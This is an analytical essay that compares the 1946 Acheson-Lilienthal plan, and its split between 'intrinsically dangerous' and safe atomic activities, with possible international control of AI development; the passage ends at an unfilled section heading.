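# Dividing Dangerous from Safe Activities in International Control: The 1946 Atomic Plan and AI

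## Background on atomic energy, AI and the 1946 report

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, formally titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, is a plan for the international control of atomic energy. The United States Department of State published it in March 1946, seven months after American bombers destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and much of the mining, refining and reactor work is the same for both. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that peaceful and military development are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A state could promise not to build bombs, keep that promise for years, and still own most of what a bomb requires. The plan therefore had to specify which activities states should be free to carry out themselves.

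The 1946 report proposed giving an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, a monopoly on every "intrinsically dangerous" activity, meaning work that solves one of the main problems of making an atomic weapon, whatever its operator intends. States and their citizens would keep the rest, including nearly all research and some kinds of power reactor, under licence and with minimal inspection.

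People who work on AI policy now ask whether a similar dividing line could separate the AI development activities that a regime controls from those it leaves free.

### From ore to fissionable material

In 1946, "atomic energy" meant energy from fission, the splitting of very heavy atomic nuclei. A neutron, one of the particles that make up a nucleus, strikes the nucleus and splits it. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Under the right conditions, this chain reaction sustains itself. A reactor holds the reaction at a steady rate to produce heat, while a bomb lets it grow uncontrollably in an instant.

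Very few substances can maintain a chain reaction, and uranium is the only natural one. Barnard and colleagues called it "the key to all foreseeable applications of atomic energy". Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, cannot maintain a chain reaction without uranium, but an operator with a fair amount of uranium to start the process can also turn thorium into an atomic explosive. The plan therefore covered both metals.

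Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of one element that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in weight. More than 99 percent of it is uranium 238, according to the Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), and only about 0.7 percent is uranium 235, the isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. There are two ways to turn this mixture into material for a weapon.

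One is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium 235. The isotopes can't be separated chemically, so the plant relies on their difference in weight, which is about one percent. Operators first turn the uranium into a gas. In a modern plant they feed the gas into fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges, where the heavier isotope drifts towards the outer edge. They link many centrifuges together so that each enriches the gas a little further. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pushed the gas through hundreds of stages of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules crossed faster, and used a tremendous amount of electricity. In 1946 the separation plants stood at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Barnard and colleagues described them as "huge and bulky in the extreme", but warned that no law of nature required this.

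Operators enrich uranium to different levels for different customers. Nearly all commercial reactors run on fuel with between 3 and 5 percent uranium 235. The Department of Energy counts uranium above 20 percent as highly enriched, but even this material has uses besides bombs, since the department lists its main uses as naval reactors, nuclear weapons and some research reactors.

The other way uses a reactor, called a "pile" in the 1940s. Ordinary reactor fuel still contains a great deal of uranium 238. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) explains that this uranium 238 absorbs some of the neutrons from the chain reaction and turns, through a series of reactions, into plutonium 239, the other material used in weapons. The spent fuel rods contain the plutonium mixed with highly radioactive waste. To extract it, operators dissolve the rods in nitric acid and separate the plutonium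 chemically, a step called reprocessing.

Reprocessing also has a civilian purpose. A normal reactor cycle uses only a small part of the energy in the fuel, and some operators recover the uranium and plutonium to reuse them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021) notes that mining fresh uranium is cheaper, because uranium is abundant, but reprocessing continues. An outsider who sees an enrichment or reprocessing plant therefore learns what its owner can make, but little about the owner's intentions.

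The 1946 report uses "fissionable material" for uranium 235 and plutonium, where current writers usually say "fissile material". Either can fuel a reactor or a bomb. In 1946 both were expensive and scarce, and making them required very large plants.

### Who wrote the report

The 1946 report grew out of the Agreed Declaration of 15 November 1945, in which the leaders of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada promised to support international control of atomic energy. They gave three reasons: the new weapons were destructive beyond anything known before, there could be no adequate military defence against them, and no single nation could keep a monopoly of them. The third was the most open to dispute, since many people thought that other countries lacked the knowledge or the industry to follow. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that in December the United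 States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to set up an Atomic Energy Commission at the United Nations. The American delegate would need a proposal to present to it.

On 7 January 1946, Secretary of State James F. Byrnes appointed a committee of five to study "controls and safeguards". Under Secretary Dean Acheson chaired it. The other members were Vannevar Bush and James B. Conant, who had run much of American wartime science; General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the bomb project; and John J. McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. At their first meeting, on 14 January, they decided that they could not usefully discuss safeguards apart from the plan those safeguards were meant to protect. They also expected other countries to look to the United States for that plan. The committee wanted it written by people who could give the job most of their time.

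On 23 January it appointed a Board of Consultants, also with five members. David Lilienthal, the chairman, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that built dams and sold electricity. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist, had directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where the bomb was developed. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company. Charles Thomas was vice president and technical director of the Monsanto Chemical Company and had managed its share of the bomb project. Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. Apart from Oppenheimer, the members ran large technical organisations, which may help explain why they proposed something like an operating company when others had thought of a police force.

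The Board first met on the day it was appointed and worked for a little over seven weeks. Its members toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, questioned scientists, engineers and geologists, and from 25 February met almost continuously. By their own account they began without much hope, expecting only to set out several options with the strengths and weaknesses of each, and to recommend none. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the five "were far apart at the outset" but that after a month they agreed that a plan was possible and what its essentials were. Summerscales names Oppenheimer as the primary author of the text.

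Acheson's committee saw a draft in early March and had the Board revise it more than once. The final version is dated 16 March 1946. Acheson forwarded it to Byrnes the next day with a letter in which his committee especially praised the division of activities, under which the international agency would take over only what was dangerous to international security and would leave "as much freedom as possible" to national and private work. The committee also reassured American readers that the United States could release its secrets in stages and that the plan did not oblige it to stop making bombs at any particular date.

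The report became public on 28 March 1946, according to a Department of State press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Byrnes released it as a basis for discussion and said in his foreword that it was not a statement of policy. The Board, too, had offered it as "a place to begin, a foundation on which to build". For security reasons, the Board had left out some of the facts behind its conclusions, so readers in 1946 had to take part of the technical case on trust. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American position, altered the plan before he took it to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union rejected it.

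### The vocabulary of AI

In this report, an AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers start with weights that do nothing useful, feed the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and let an algorithm adjust the weights each time the model makes a mistake. This process is called a training run.

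Developers train AI models on specialised chips, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for computer graphics and can do many simple calculations at once. They install these chips in data centres, large buildings full of linked computers with the power and cooling to run them. The first stage of training a leading model, which requires the most computation, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips, data and staff for such a model cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

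"Compute" means computing power. Some writers use it for the hardware and others for the amount of calculation. The unit for the amount is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOPS, with an S, often means a rate, operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats FLOP as a stock and FLOPS as a flow, like the litres in a tank and the litres per minute through a pipe.

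The arithmetic shows why the difference matters. A petaFLOP is 10<sup>15</sup> operations. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a machine that performs one petaFLOP every second gets through 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Suppose a training run needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in total. Then

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 1.16 million days,

which is more than 3,000 years. A data centre that works 10,000 times as fast finishes the same run in about 116 days. The size of the run has not changed, only the speed. A rule about training runs would normally count total FLOP, and a rule about chips or data centres would count FLOP per second.

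After the main phase of training, developers usually train the model further on smaller, more specific data, or reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones. Adjusting a finished model this way is called fine-tuning, and it takes much less compute than building a model from scratch. Developers also improve a model's results by letting it calculate for longer before it answers. Earlier gains in AI came mostly from larger models and more training data, but these two methods account for a growing share of recent improvement.

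Running a trained model is called inference. Each use takes a tiny amount of compute compared with the training run, although use by millions of people adds up. According to Stanford University figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the cost of inference for a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

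Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model and fine-tune it. Many companies keep their weights private and let customers send requests over the internet, which allows the companies to place filters around the model, watch for misuse and close accounts. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Organisations without the chips to train a model can take a smaller open-weight one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own needs. They can also remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. *The Open-Weight Paradox* treats this benefit and this risk as inseparable.

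### Why people ask about AI now

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons everywhere in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press, and thinks they are leading policy astray. Some of her examples are about a race to develop AI. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the bomb, to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the US Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2".

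Others look to the nuclear field for methods of control. Since mid-2023, academics, companies, states and public figures, including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, have called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) traces the idea. A smaller group has returned to the 1946 concept of international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, highlights a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues that explicitly revives that concept.

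The subject became more pressing in 2026. In July a United Nations panel of 40 scientists reported that nobody can currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*). By mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies had made new commitments related to a proposed slowdown, and the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collected experts' views on what these would mean. The Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis asked, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" in an interview with Summerscales about the 1946 negotiations.

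At least one detailed proposal already divides AI into dangerous and safe parts. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want governments to halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities and preserve access to current applications, which they consider safe. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival.

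## What made an activity "intrinsically dangerous"

The simplest plan in 1946 would have given the Atomic Development Authority ownership of every mine, reactor and laboratory in the field, so nobody would have had to separate dangerous activities from safe ones. Barnard and colleagues rejected this because they thought such a monopoly would be "hard to live under". It would disrupt American industry, irritate the people it governed and encourage some of the same suspicion and deceit as a system of national plants and foreign inspectors. In time, the plan might lose public support. They also wanted experts outside the Authority to keep working in the field, so that its staff could learn from them and not become an inbred bureaucracy. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, says more bluntly that the Board recognised that a total monopoly would not be acceptable politically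 or economically.

The Board therefore needed a rule for deciding what to take. It set one out in a chapter of about five pages on "safe" and "dangerous" activities (the quotation marks are the Board's).

### Three tests, any one of which is enough

Under the Board's definition, an activity is dangerous if it "offers a solution" to one of the three major problems of making atomic weapons:

1. getting the raw materials;
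2. producing plutonium and uranium 235 in suitable quality and quantity;
3. using these materials to make weapons.

The plant may solve the problem as it stands or after only "subtle alterations". A reactor that produces heat today is already dangerous if it could produce bomb material after what the Board called "relatively minor operational changes".

An activity was considered dangerous if it met any one of the three tests. A bomb requires a solution to all three problems, so a country with only a uranium mine cannot build one, but the Board still classed the mine as dangerous. It likewise classed an enrichment plant as dangerous even if its owner had no ore or weapons factory, and a weapons factory as dangerous even if someone else controlled the fissionable material.

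Controlling all three stages gave the plan a margin for failure. Firm control of one should in principle have been enough, since a bomb depends on all three, and uranium was the obvious candidate. Barnard and colleagues wrote that absolute control of uranium would be an adequate safeguard as far as raw materials went, but they did not count on achieving it. They included thorium as a precaution in case some uranium escaped control. In its *Report to the Security Council* (1946), finished that December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission applied similar reasoning to the whole chain, saying that safeguards at any one stage depend largely on those at the others.

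The three tests are also narrower than the Board's earlier description of dangerous activities as those that "are or could be made steps in the production of atomic bombs". Generating electricity or teaching physics could be such a step, but neither solves a major problem of making a bomb, so neither counts as dangerous under the three tests. The tests also exclude some work that sounds alarming, such as separating and purifying radioactive isotopes. The Board thought this complicated industrial process posed no threat to security and that states and companies should take it up.

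### Small quantities and untrusted operators

Read literally, the tests would cover a university laboratory with a gram of plutonium. The Board avoided this by exempting any quantity of material that was small compared with the amount needed for a weapon, and any plant whose rate of production was small by the same measure.

Most people in 1946 could not have applied this exemption, because the amount of material a weapon needs was secret. The UN Atomic Energy Commission had to work from published information. It assumed a supply of a thousand tonnes of natural uranium a year, containing about 7,000 kilograms of uranium 235, and concluded that this would make between 70 and 3,500 bombs, which works out to between 2 and 100 kilograms per bomb. On those figures, a laboratory with 5 kilograms had anywhere from a twentieth of what one bomb needs to enough for two and a half bombs. The Authority's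 staff would eventually have known the real number, but most of the governments negotiating over the plan did not.

The Board also considered the quality of the material. It believed that operators could denature uranium 235 and plutonium, which means mixing in another isotope so that the material still works as fuel but is hard to use in a weapon. Quantity and quality together gave a working rule for any installation that used fissionable material:

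| | Too little for a bomb | Enough for a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| **Denatured** | Safe, if the installation does not itself make large quantities of suitable material | Possibly safe, with some supervision |
| **Not denatured** | Possibly safe, with some supervision | Dangerous |

The Board called a plant dangerous if it used or made large amounts of material that was "not necessarily denatured". An operator could not avoid this classification by promising to denature the product.

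The Board separately defined safe activities as those that, with a minimum of supervision, are "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons". This has to be true "without reliance on the conscious determination of the operators", so safety should not depend on their good intentions. For example, a hospital's radioactive tracers are useless for a bomb even if its director has secret orders from a war ministry.

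Neither definition covers an activity that solves none of the three major problems but is still physically capable of contributing something to a weapon. The Board wrote that one of the hardest tasks in drafting a charter would be to provide for such activities "near the middle of the spectrum", where the division was less sharp.

### The two lists

The Board named three kinds of safe work:

- the use of radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry;
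- small reactors that run on denatured fuel at low power;
- large power reactors that run on denatured fuel and contain no additional uranium or thorium.

It named four kinds of dangerous work:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, "to a lesser extent", thorium;
- enriching uranium 235 by any method then known;
- operating reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it;
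- research and development in atomic explosives.

Explosives research differs from the other three activities, which are industrial operations, because its purpose is to learn something. The Board did not want to ban it because it thought a ban would be hard to enforce and ignorance about such destructive weapons was itself dangerous. The Authority would therefore do this research, partly because only the best-informed body could tell where the line between dangerous and safe activities belonged. The Board saw all other research as the field with the greatest opportunities for states, universities and companies.

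The lists were also provisional. The Board wrote that it would classify the four activities as dangerous "at the present time", and it limited the entry on enrichment to known methods.

### Five facilities in one country

Suppose a country has plans for five facilities. The 1946 rules would sort them as follows.

| Facility | Does it solve one of the three problems? | Class | Who may run it |
|---|---|---|---|
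| Tracer laboratory | No | Safe | States, universities and companies |
| Small research reactor | No: its fuel is denatured and too little for a bomb, and it makes very little new material | Safe | The same, under licence |
| Large power reactor on denatured fuel | Not as built | Safe, but marginal | The same, under licence and with frequent visits |
| Plutonium-producing reactor | Yes: production of fissionable material | Dangerous | The Authority only |
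| Uranium mine | Yes: raw materials | Dangerous | The Authority only |

The Board called tracer laboratories perhaps the clearest case of a safe activity and saw no safety reason to limit them at all. A tracer is a radioactive substance that researchers can follow through a body or a machine by its radiation, and it cannot sustain a chain reaction.

The research reactor contains fissionable material, so the country would have to send the reactor's design to the Authority for approval and lease the fuel. The Authority's scientists would visit from time to time, as fellow researchers and as inspectors. In return, the country would get an intense source of neutrons for physics, chemistry and biology. It could also make radioactive materials that decay too quickly for a distant plant to supply.

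It is less clear how many of these reactors a country could have. The Board thought that even a dozen or more would pose no real danger. The UN Atomic Energy Commission was slightly more careful, calling them unimportant as sources of diversion "unless present in large numbers". According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, 2021 lecture notes from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, such a reactor might take a decade or more to make enough plutonium for a bomb. If it took exactly a decade, twelve together would need only ten months. The Board's claim holds only for reactors much slower than that. The Board exempted each installation separately and proposed a limit on each reactor's power, but none on a country's total.

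A plutonium-producing reactor turns uranium into plutonium in quantity even if its owner wants only the heat. The Board thought that production plants, meaning these reactors and the separation plants, might be the most dangerous operations of all, because they produce the material that goes into a bomb.

The mine is at the other end of the process, and here the UN commission's analysis differed from the Board's simple division. The commission wrote that diversion becomes more immediately dangerous at later stages, because fewer steps, fewer plants and less time separate the material from a weapon. Stolen ore would not be an immediate danger, but the commission still gave special importance to raw materials because no later operation can proceed without them. It also thought them comparatively easy to track. A mine handles large quantities of ore by conventional methods. A refinery or metal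 plant handles less material and loses some of it in normal processing, so an operator there can pass off a theft as ordinary waste. The case for including mines therefore rests more on their usefulness as a point of control than on how close they are to a bomb.

### The power reactor

The Board called large power reactors, meaning plants of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, "more marginal from the standpoint of safety". A reactor that consumes one kilogram of uranium 235 a day releases energy at a rate of about a million kilowatts, by the UN commission's figures. The Board's reactors would thus have burned about 0.1 to 1 kilogram a day, or roughly 36 to 365 kilograms a year, which is too much for any exemption for small quantities to cover. Barnard and colleagues accepted that the material from a single reactor might make a small number of weapons.

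They called the reactor safe because of its fuel and design. The fuel would be denatured. The rest of the reactor would contain no additional uranium or thorium for spare neutrons to turn into new fissionable material, so it would only use up what the Authority had supplied.

A state that wanted bombs from such a reactor would have to:

1. shut the reactor down;
2. clean the radioactive waste products out of the fuel;
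3. separate the fissionable material from the isotope that denatured it, which the Board called "a fairly major technical undertaking";
4. build plants for making weapons.

The Board thought this might take two or three years. It also thought that the steps were so conspicuous that other countries would notice.

A state might also try to keep the reactor running but replace some of its inert structure with uranium, so that it started to make plutonium. This sounds much like the "subtle alterations" that make an activity dangerous. The Board proposed making the alteration difficult. The Authority would review the design and perhaps inspect the construction. It might require the builders to use iron or lead as structural material and to make those parts impossible to remove. Its engineers would then visit often, mainly to give technical help, and would see the plant while there. Barnard and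 colleagues expected these visits to work much better than a formal inspection.

The UN commission was less confident. It pointed out that a state could redesign and rebuild a power reactor for other purposes, and that the fuel supply would need safeguards in any case. If the reactor regenerated its own fuel, the commission wanted the same strict safeguards as for a large plutonium-producing reactor.

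The Board's argument has a weakness that does not depend on the engineering. Its definition requires a safe activity to be physically incapable of contributing to a weapon, but a power reactor of this kind could contribute to one after two or three years of work. The Board instead offered a long delay and a good chance of detection, which are valuable but provide a weaker kind of safety than the tracer laboratory has.

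The 1946 report also expected a delay if a state seized the Authority's own plants. In a passage quoted in Sokolski's slides, *Early International Nuclear Controls*, the Board estimated that the state would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. So the warning time was two or three years for a reactor on the safe list and at least one year for plants on the dangerous list. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is for a small number of weapons and the second is for a militarily important number. The second also assumes that the Authority has kept its stockpiles small and its designs as harmless as possible. Even so, the two classes look closer together than their names suggest. Within weeks, scientists advising the government had warned against counting on denatured fuel for even one year's delay unless there was reasonable assurance that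 no suitable separation plant existed.

The technical case for putting the power reactor on the safe list was real, but the Board also had a strong motive to accept it. Barnard and colleagues attached "some importance" to these reactors because they would open much of atomic power to states and private companies. Without them, the national share of the field would have been mainly research and isotopes. The Board also thought it fortunate that the Authority would not have enough fuel to license any power reactors for several years, because engineers could use the delay to study how to supervise them.

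Later readers have criticized this class more than any other. Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, lists nuclear power plants under "on 2nd thought, not so safe". The Center's lecture notes take the class to include reactors that run on low-enriched or even natural uranium. The Board's description is narrower, since its safe reactor makes no new fissionable material. An ordinary commercial reactor today does not meet that condition, because the uranium 238 in its fuel turns into plutonium.

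### Why the safe work depended on the dangerous work

Barnard and colleagues stated explicitly that no installation they regarded as safe could produce the fuel for a safe reactor. Making denatured uranium 235 requires a mine and an enrichment plant, and making denatured plutonium requires a mine and a plutonium-producing reactor. The Authority would need to build up a considerable stockpile before the first safe power reactor could run.

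The Board also estimated the proportions. For every kilowatt from safe reactors, it wrote, dangerous reactors must generate about one kilowatt while they make the fuel. It did not show its working, but the physics gives a reason for the figure. In a plutonium-producing reactor, each fission releases energy and two or three neutrons. One neutron causes the next fission, and up to about one more turns a nucleus of uranium 238 into plutonium. That plutonium nucleus later splits in a safe reactor and releases about as much energy as the original fission did. If each fission in the dangerous reactor makes *r* nuclei of plutonium, then over the long run

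safe power ÷ dangerous power ≈ *r*,

and the dangerous share of all atomic power is about 1 ÷ (1 + *r*). When *r* is 1, the share is one half, which is the Board's figure. When *r* is 0.8, it rises to about 56 percent. The calculation applies only to fuel from reactors. An enrichment plant consumes electricity and generates none.

About half of a large atomic power industry would have been an international monopoly, and the other half would have been open to competition. The plutonium-producing reactors of 1946 did not run hot enough to generate electricity, so the Authority would first have had to design better ones. It would have become a major electricity producer inside the countries that hosted its plants. The Board asked how an international agency could distribute so much electricity within a national economy, and did not claim to have a full answer.

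This dependence also ruled out a simpler treaty that banned the dangerous activities and allowed the safe ones, because the safe reactors would never receive any fuel. Barnard and colleagues concluded that no atomic energy programme could be safe at every stage regardless of its operators' motives. Someone had to run the mines and production plants, and the world had to be able to trust them. If an international body ran these, states could run the remaining plants without the same need for trust. The activities on the safe list were safe only as part of the whole plan, because a state with its own enrichment plant could have removed the denaturing isotope from its reactor fuel and turned a "safe" reactor into a store of bomb material.

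### How intrinsic was the danger?

Much of the Board's reasoning made the danger of an activity depend on its circumstances, although "intrinsically dangerous" suggests that the danger belongs to the activity itself. For the purposes of control, a large stock of plutonium is dangerous but a few grams are not. Replacing the iron around a power reactor's fuel with uranium makes a safe reactor dangerous. Supervision also matters. In the Department of State's press release of April 1946, the scientists described the activities open to states as safe because of "the nature of the plant, the materials, the ease of inspection and control". Ease of inspection depends partly on the plant, but also on how many inspectors there are and where they may go.

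The danger of an activity also depended on who ran it. The Board thought that the dangerous activities would be "far less dangerous" if an international organisation ran them than if competing nations did. The chapter with the two lists describes the second as activities dangerous "for national exploitation". The added danger of national ownership came from what a rival state might do with a mine and its ore, and from how neighbouring states would react.

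Whether an activity was "intrinsically dangerous" did not depend on the operator's declared purpose. A plutonium-producing reactor solves the problem of producing bomb material whether its owner wants heat or bombs, and a competent visitor can tell this from the plant alone. In that limited sense, "intrinsic" is accurate for large mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Calling the power reactor intrinsically safe would be misleading, because its safety came from arrangements that the Authority would have had to maintain.

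In practice the plan had more than two levels of control. Tracer work was free of control. Research reactors needed a licence and an occasional visit. Power reactors needed a licence, a design review and frequent visits. Only the Authority could carry out the remaining activities. These levels fit the facts better than a simple division into "safe" and "dangerous", and the Board acknowledged that the distinction could be useful "without being completely sharp". But the Authority's legal monopoly needed a definite boundary, which for reactors the Board placed between a large plant that only consumed fissionable material and a similar plant that also produced it.

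## Forbidding the activity instead of the purpose

The Authority needed a definite boundary because the Board wanted violations that an outsider could recognise on sight. Under most early proposals, states would "outlaw" the bomb, keep their mines and reactors for peaceful work, and admit inspectors to check for cheating. That is a rule against the purpose, because the same reactor is lawful or unlawful depending on what its owner means to do with the plutonium. The Board started from this idea and studied it in some detail before unanimously rejecting it. It proposed instead a rule against the activity, which a state would break by building the reactor, whatever its purpose.

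Their argument has five steps:

1. Peaceful and military atomic work are largely the same work.
2. Inspectors of national plants would therefore have to judge what each owner intends.
3. Rivalry between the states that own such plants makes evasion tempting.
4. If only the Authority may mine or enrich uranium, anyone else's mine or plant is itself the violation.
5. A monopoly of everything would be intolerable, so the ban must leave some safe work to states.

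The overlap between peaceful and military work is a physical fact. The other steps in the argument are claims about inspectors and governments, and American officials challenged several of them within weeks.

### The trouble with inspecting national plants

The Board and a technical committee from the Manhattan District, the army organisation that ran the bomb project, worked out what inspection would involve. In the Department of State report of March 1946, the Board concluded that every stage from ore to weapon needed some control and that no single checkpoint was reliable enough on its own. Inspectors would have to understand a plant as well as its operators did. They would also have to keep up with research, since they could not search intelligently for a device if they had never heard of the principle behind it.

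The Board cited an estimate that one gaseous diffusion plant under national management would need 300 inspectors. Besides checking meters and accounts, they would question staff of any rank and keep track of where scientists worked, and probably students too. The Board expected the hosts to resent this, Americans as much as anyone, and some governments to threaten or bribe the inspectors. It also doubted that good scientists would take the job. Elsewhere in the Department of State report, it compared a purely policing agency to the "prohibition squads" that had enforced the American ban on alcohol.

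The staffing complaints are the weaker part of this case. Governments that feared a surprise atomic attack could presumably have paid people well to do dull work. Friction and expense are good reasons to want fewer inspectors, but they are not evidence that a well-staffed inspectorate would reach the wrong answer.

The Board itself put more weight on politics. Suppose two rival states each own a plutonium-producing reactor and have promised to use it only for heat. Each could divert plutonium without building another reactor, and each knows the other could too. A secret stock of bombs would be most useful to whichever state had it first, because the bomb is so effective in a surprise attack. So either government might start a secret programme merely because it suspected the other of having one. The Board wrote in the Department of State report that in these conditions a ban on military use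 would "stimulate and encourage surreptitious evasions".

International ownership would have removed only part of this rivalry. The Authority's plants would still have stood in some country, whose army could seize them. The Board knew this and wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles so that no state gained a strategic advantage. Governments would then have had a new reason to compete, over where the plants went.

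### The "red light"

Under the Board's plan, only the Authority could lawfully own a uranium mine. Opening any other mine would be a "red light" in itself, and nobody would need to ask why a state had done it. The same would hold for a plutonium-producing reactor, even if its builder said it was for generating electricity. The Board thought a state's interference with one of the Authority's own plants would be an even clearer warning.

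The Department of State report's criteria for an adequate plan also require that danger signals come early enough for other nations to respond. A ban on mining meets this criterion well because, as Wu points out, the violation occurs at the start of the process, when most of the work on a weapon remains to be done.

Forbidding the activity itself makes violations easier to recognize. Suppose that 50 enrichment plants operate lawfully around the world and that one owner is diverting uranium to a bomb. An observer who sees one of the plants, and knows nothing else about it, has a 2 percent chance of looking at a violation. If only the Authority may enrich uranium, the chance is 100 percent for any plant that does not belong to it.

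Inspectors would do better than 2 percent, of course. Say that a visit detects a diversion 90 percent of the time, but also raises a false alarm at 5 percent of honest plants. If inspectors visit all 50, they can expect 0.9 true alarms and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is correct is then

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 2.45) ≈ 27 percent.

That is a large improvement, but an accused government could still truthfully reply that most alarms are false. Other governments would have to decide whether to act against it on such evidence. The owner of an unauthorised plant has no such defence.

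The figure of 100 percent holds only if the observer has identified the plant correctly. From a distance, a large building with heavy power lines might be an enrichment plant or an aluminium works. Under the monopoly, observers have to determine what a building is instead of what its operators intend. This is usually easier, though someone may still have to go inside.

The rule does not make a hidden plant easier to find. If outsiders have a 30 percent chance of noticing a well-hidden plant, that chance is the same whether or not the plant is legal. But the monopoly does close off the easier route, which is to divert material from a lawful plant that everyone already knows about. A state that may not own a plant has to build one in secret or seize one from the Authority.

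### Why not ban everything?

If an unauthorised plant is such good evidence, the simplest rule would ban all atomic work, so that any reactor would be a warning sign. The Board admitted that this would be tempting if atomic energy could only be used for destruction, but it has other uses, and the Board thought that an "army of inspectors roaming the earth" could not suppress them all. It also believed that attempts to suppress scientific curiosity lead to subversion and secret police. Reserving all atomic work for the Authority would have kept the benefits, but the Board had already rejected a total monopoly.

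Leaving safe work alone would have protected the freedom of scientists and companies. It would also have kept the red lights informative, a reason the Board did not spell out. A red light is informative only if hardly anyone has an innocent reason to set it off. Under a total monopoly, a hospital that bought radioactive tracers from an unauthorised supplier would have committed the same offence as a state that built a secret reactor. The Authority would soon have had a long list of violations, nearly all of them harmless, and would have had to ask about intentions again to find the serious ones.

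### Could a state hide the whole programme?

The Board accepted that a state might conceal a particular mine or factory by camouflage or by a remote location, but it argued that making a bomb requires a series of difficult operations. In the Department of State report, it called the effort from mine to bomb "so vast" that a programme large enough to threaten anyone should be impossible to hide. For example, separation plants need a lot of electricity, and the Board wanted the Authority to learn about this demand through its dealings with the power industry.

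Suppose that a secret programme needs five facilities: a mine, a refinery, a reactor, a plant to extract the plutonium and a weapons factory. If outsiders have a 30 percent chance of noticing each one, independently of the others, the chance that they notice at least one is

1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 83 percent.

Under the monopoly, one sighting of a national plant is enough to show a violation, whereas with 50 lawful national plants, even several sightings might prove nothing. This is the best part of the Board's reply, because the prohibition and the length of the process strengthen each other.

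But the calculation assumes that the five chances are independent, and often they would not be. A government that keeps foreigners out of the country hides all its facilities at once, which lowers the overall chance of detection towards 30 percent. Wu also observes that the Board gave little thought to a black market in fissionable material. A state that bought its plutonium might need only two facilities, a workshop to purify it and a weapons factory, and the same formula then gives 51 percent.

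The Soviet Union was running a secret programme of this kind while the Board was writing. According to Wu, it resumed nuclear research in 1944 under an information blackout. In 1946 Byrnes told Baruch's team he had the impression that the Russians did not know much about atomic energy, and the team noted that Conant had learned nothing about it on a visit to Moscow. General Groves had guessed that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, but it exploded one in 1949. This suggests that "impossible to hide" was true only for outsiders who could get in and look. It was not a fair test of the Board's plan, though, because no Authority existed and foreigners could hardly travel in the country.

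Conant and Groves had raised that issue when the Board first showed its draft to Acheson's committee. Both thought the draft understated the need for inspection and described it too negatively, and Conant considered freedom of access vital. Lilienthal readily agreed to changes, although Wu finds that the overall tone remained negative. The final text calls inspection a "vital" component of any system of safeguards. In its letter at the front of the report by Barnard and colleagues, Acheson's committee also praised an agency whose development work would be "coupled with powers of inspection and supervision".

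The plan gave the Authority several ways into a country. Its geologists could return to any region for a new survey, its engineers could visit licensed reactors, and its own staff would run the mines and production plants. The plan called for no other systematic inspection. If the Authority suspected a plant it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to admit inspectors. But the best evidence would often be inside the plant. The Board said little about what would happen if the government refused, and conceded that the idea raised "a host of questions".

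I think Conant and Groves were right on the main point, but their objection strengthens the plan more than it defeats it. Prohibiting the activity makes it a violation, while a right to look for it helps inspectors detect violations.

### Ownership and the will to act

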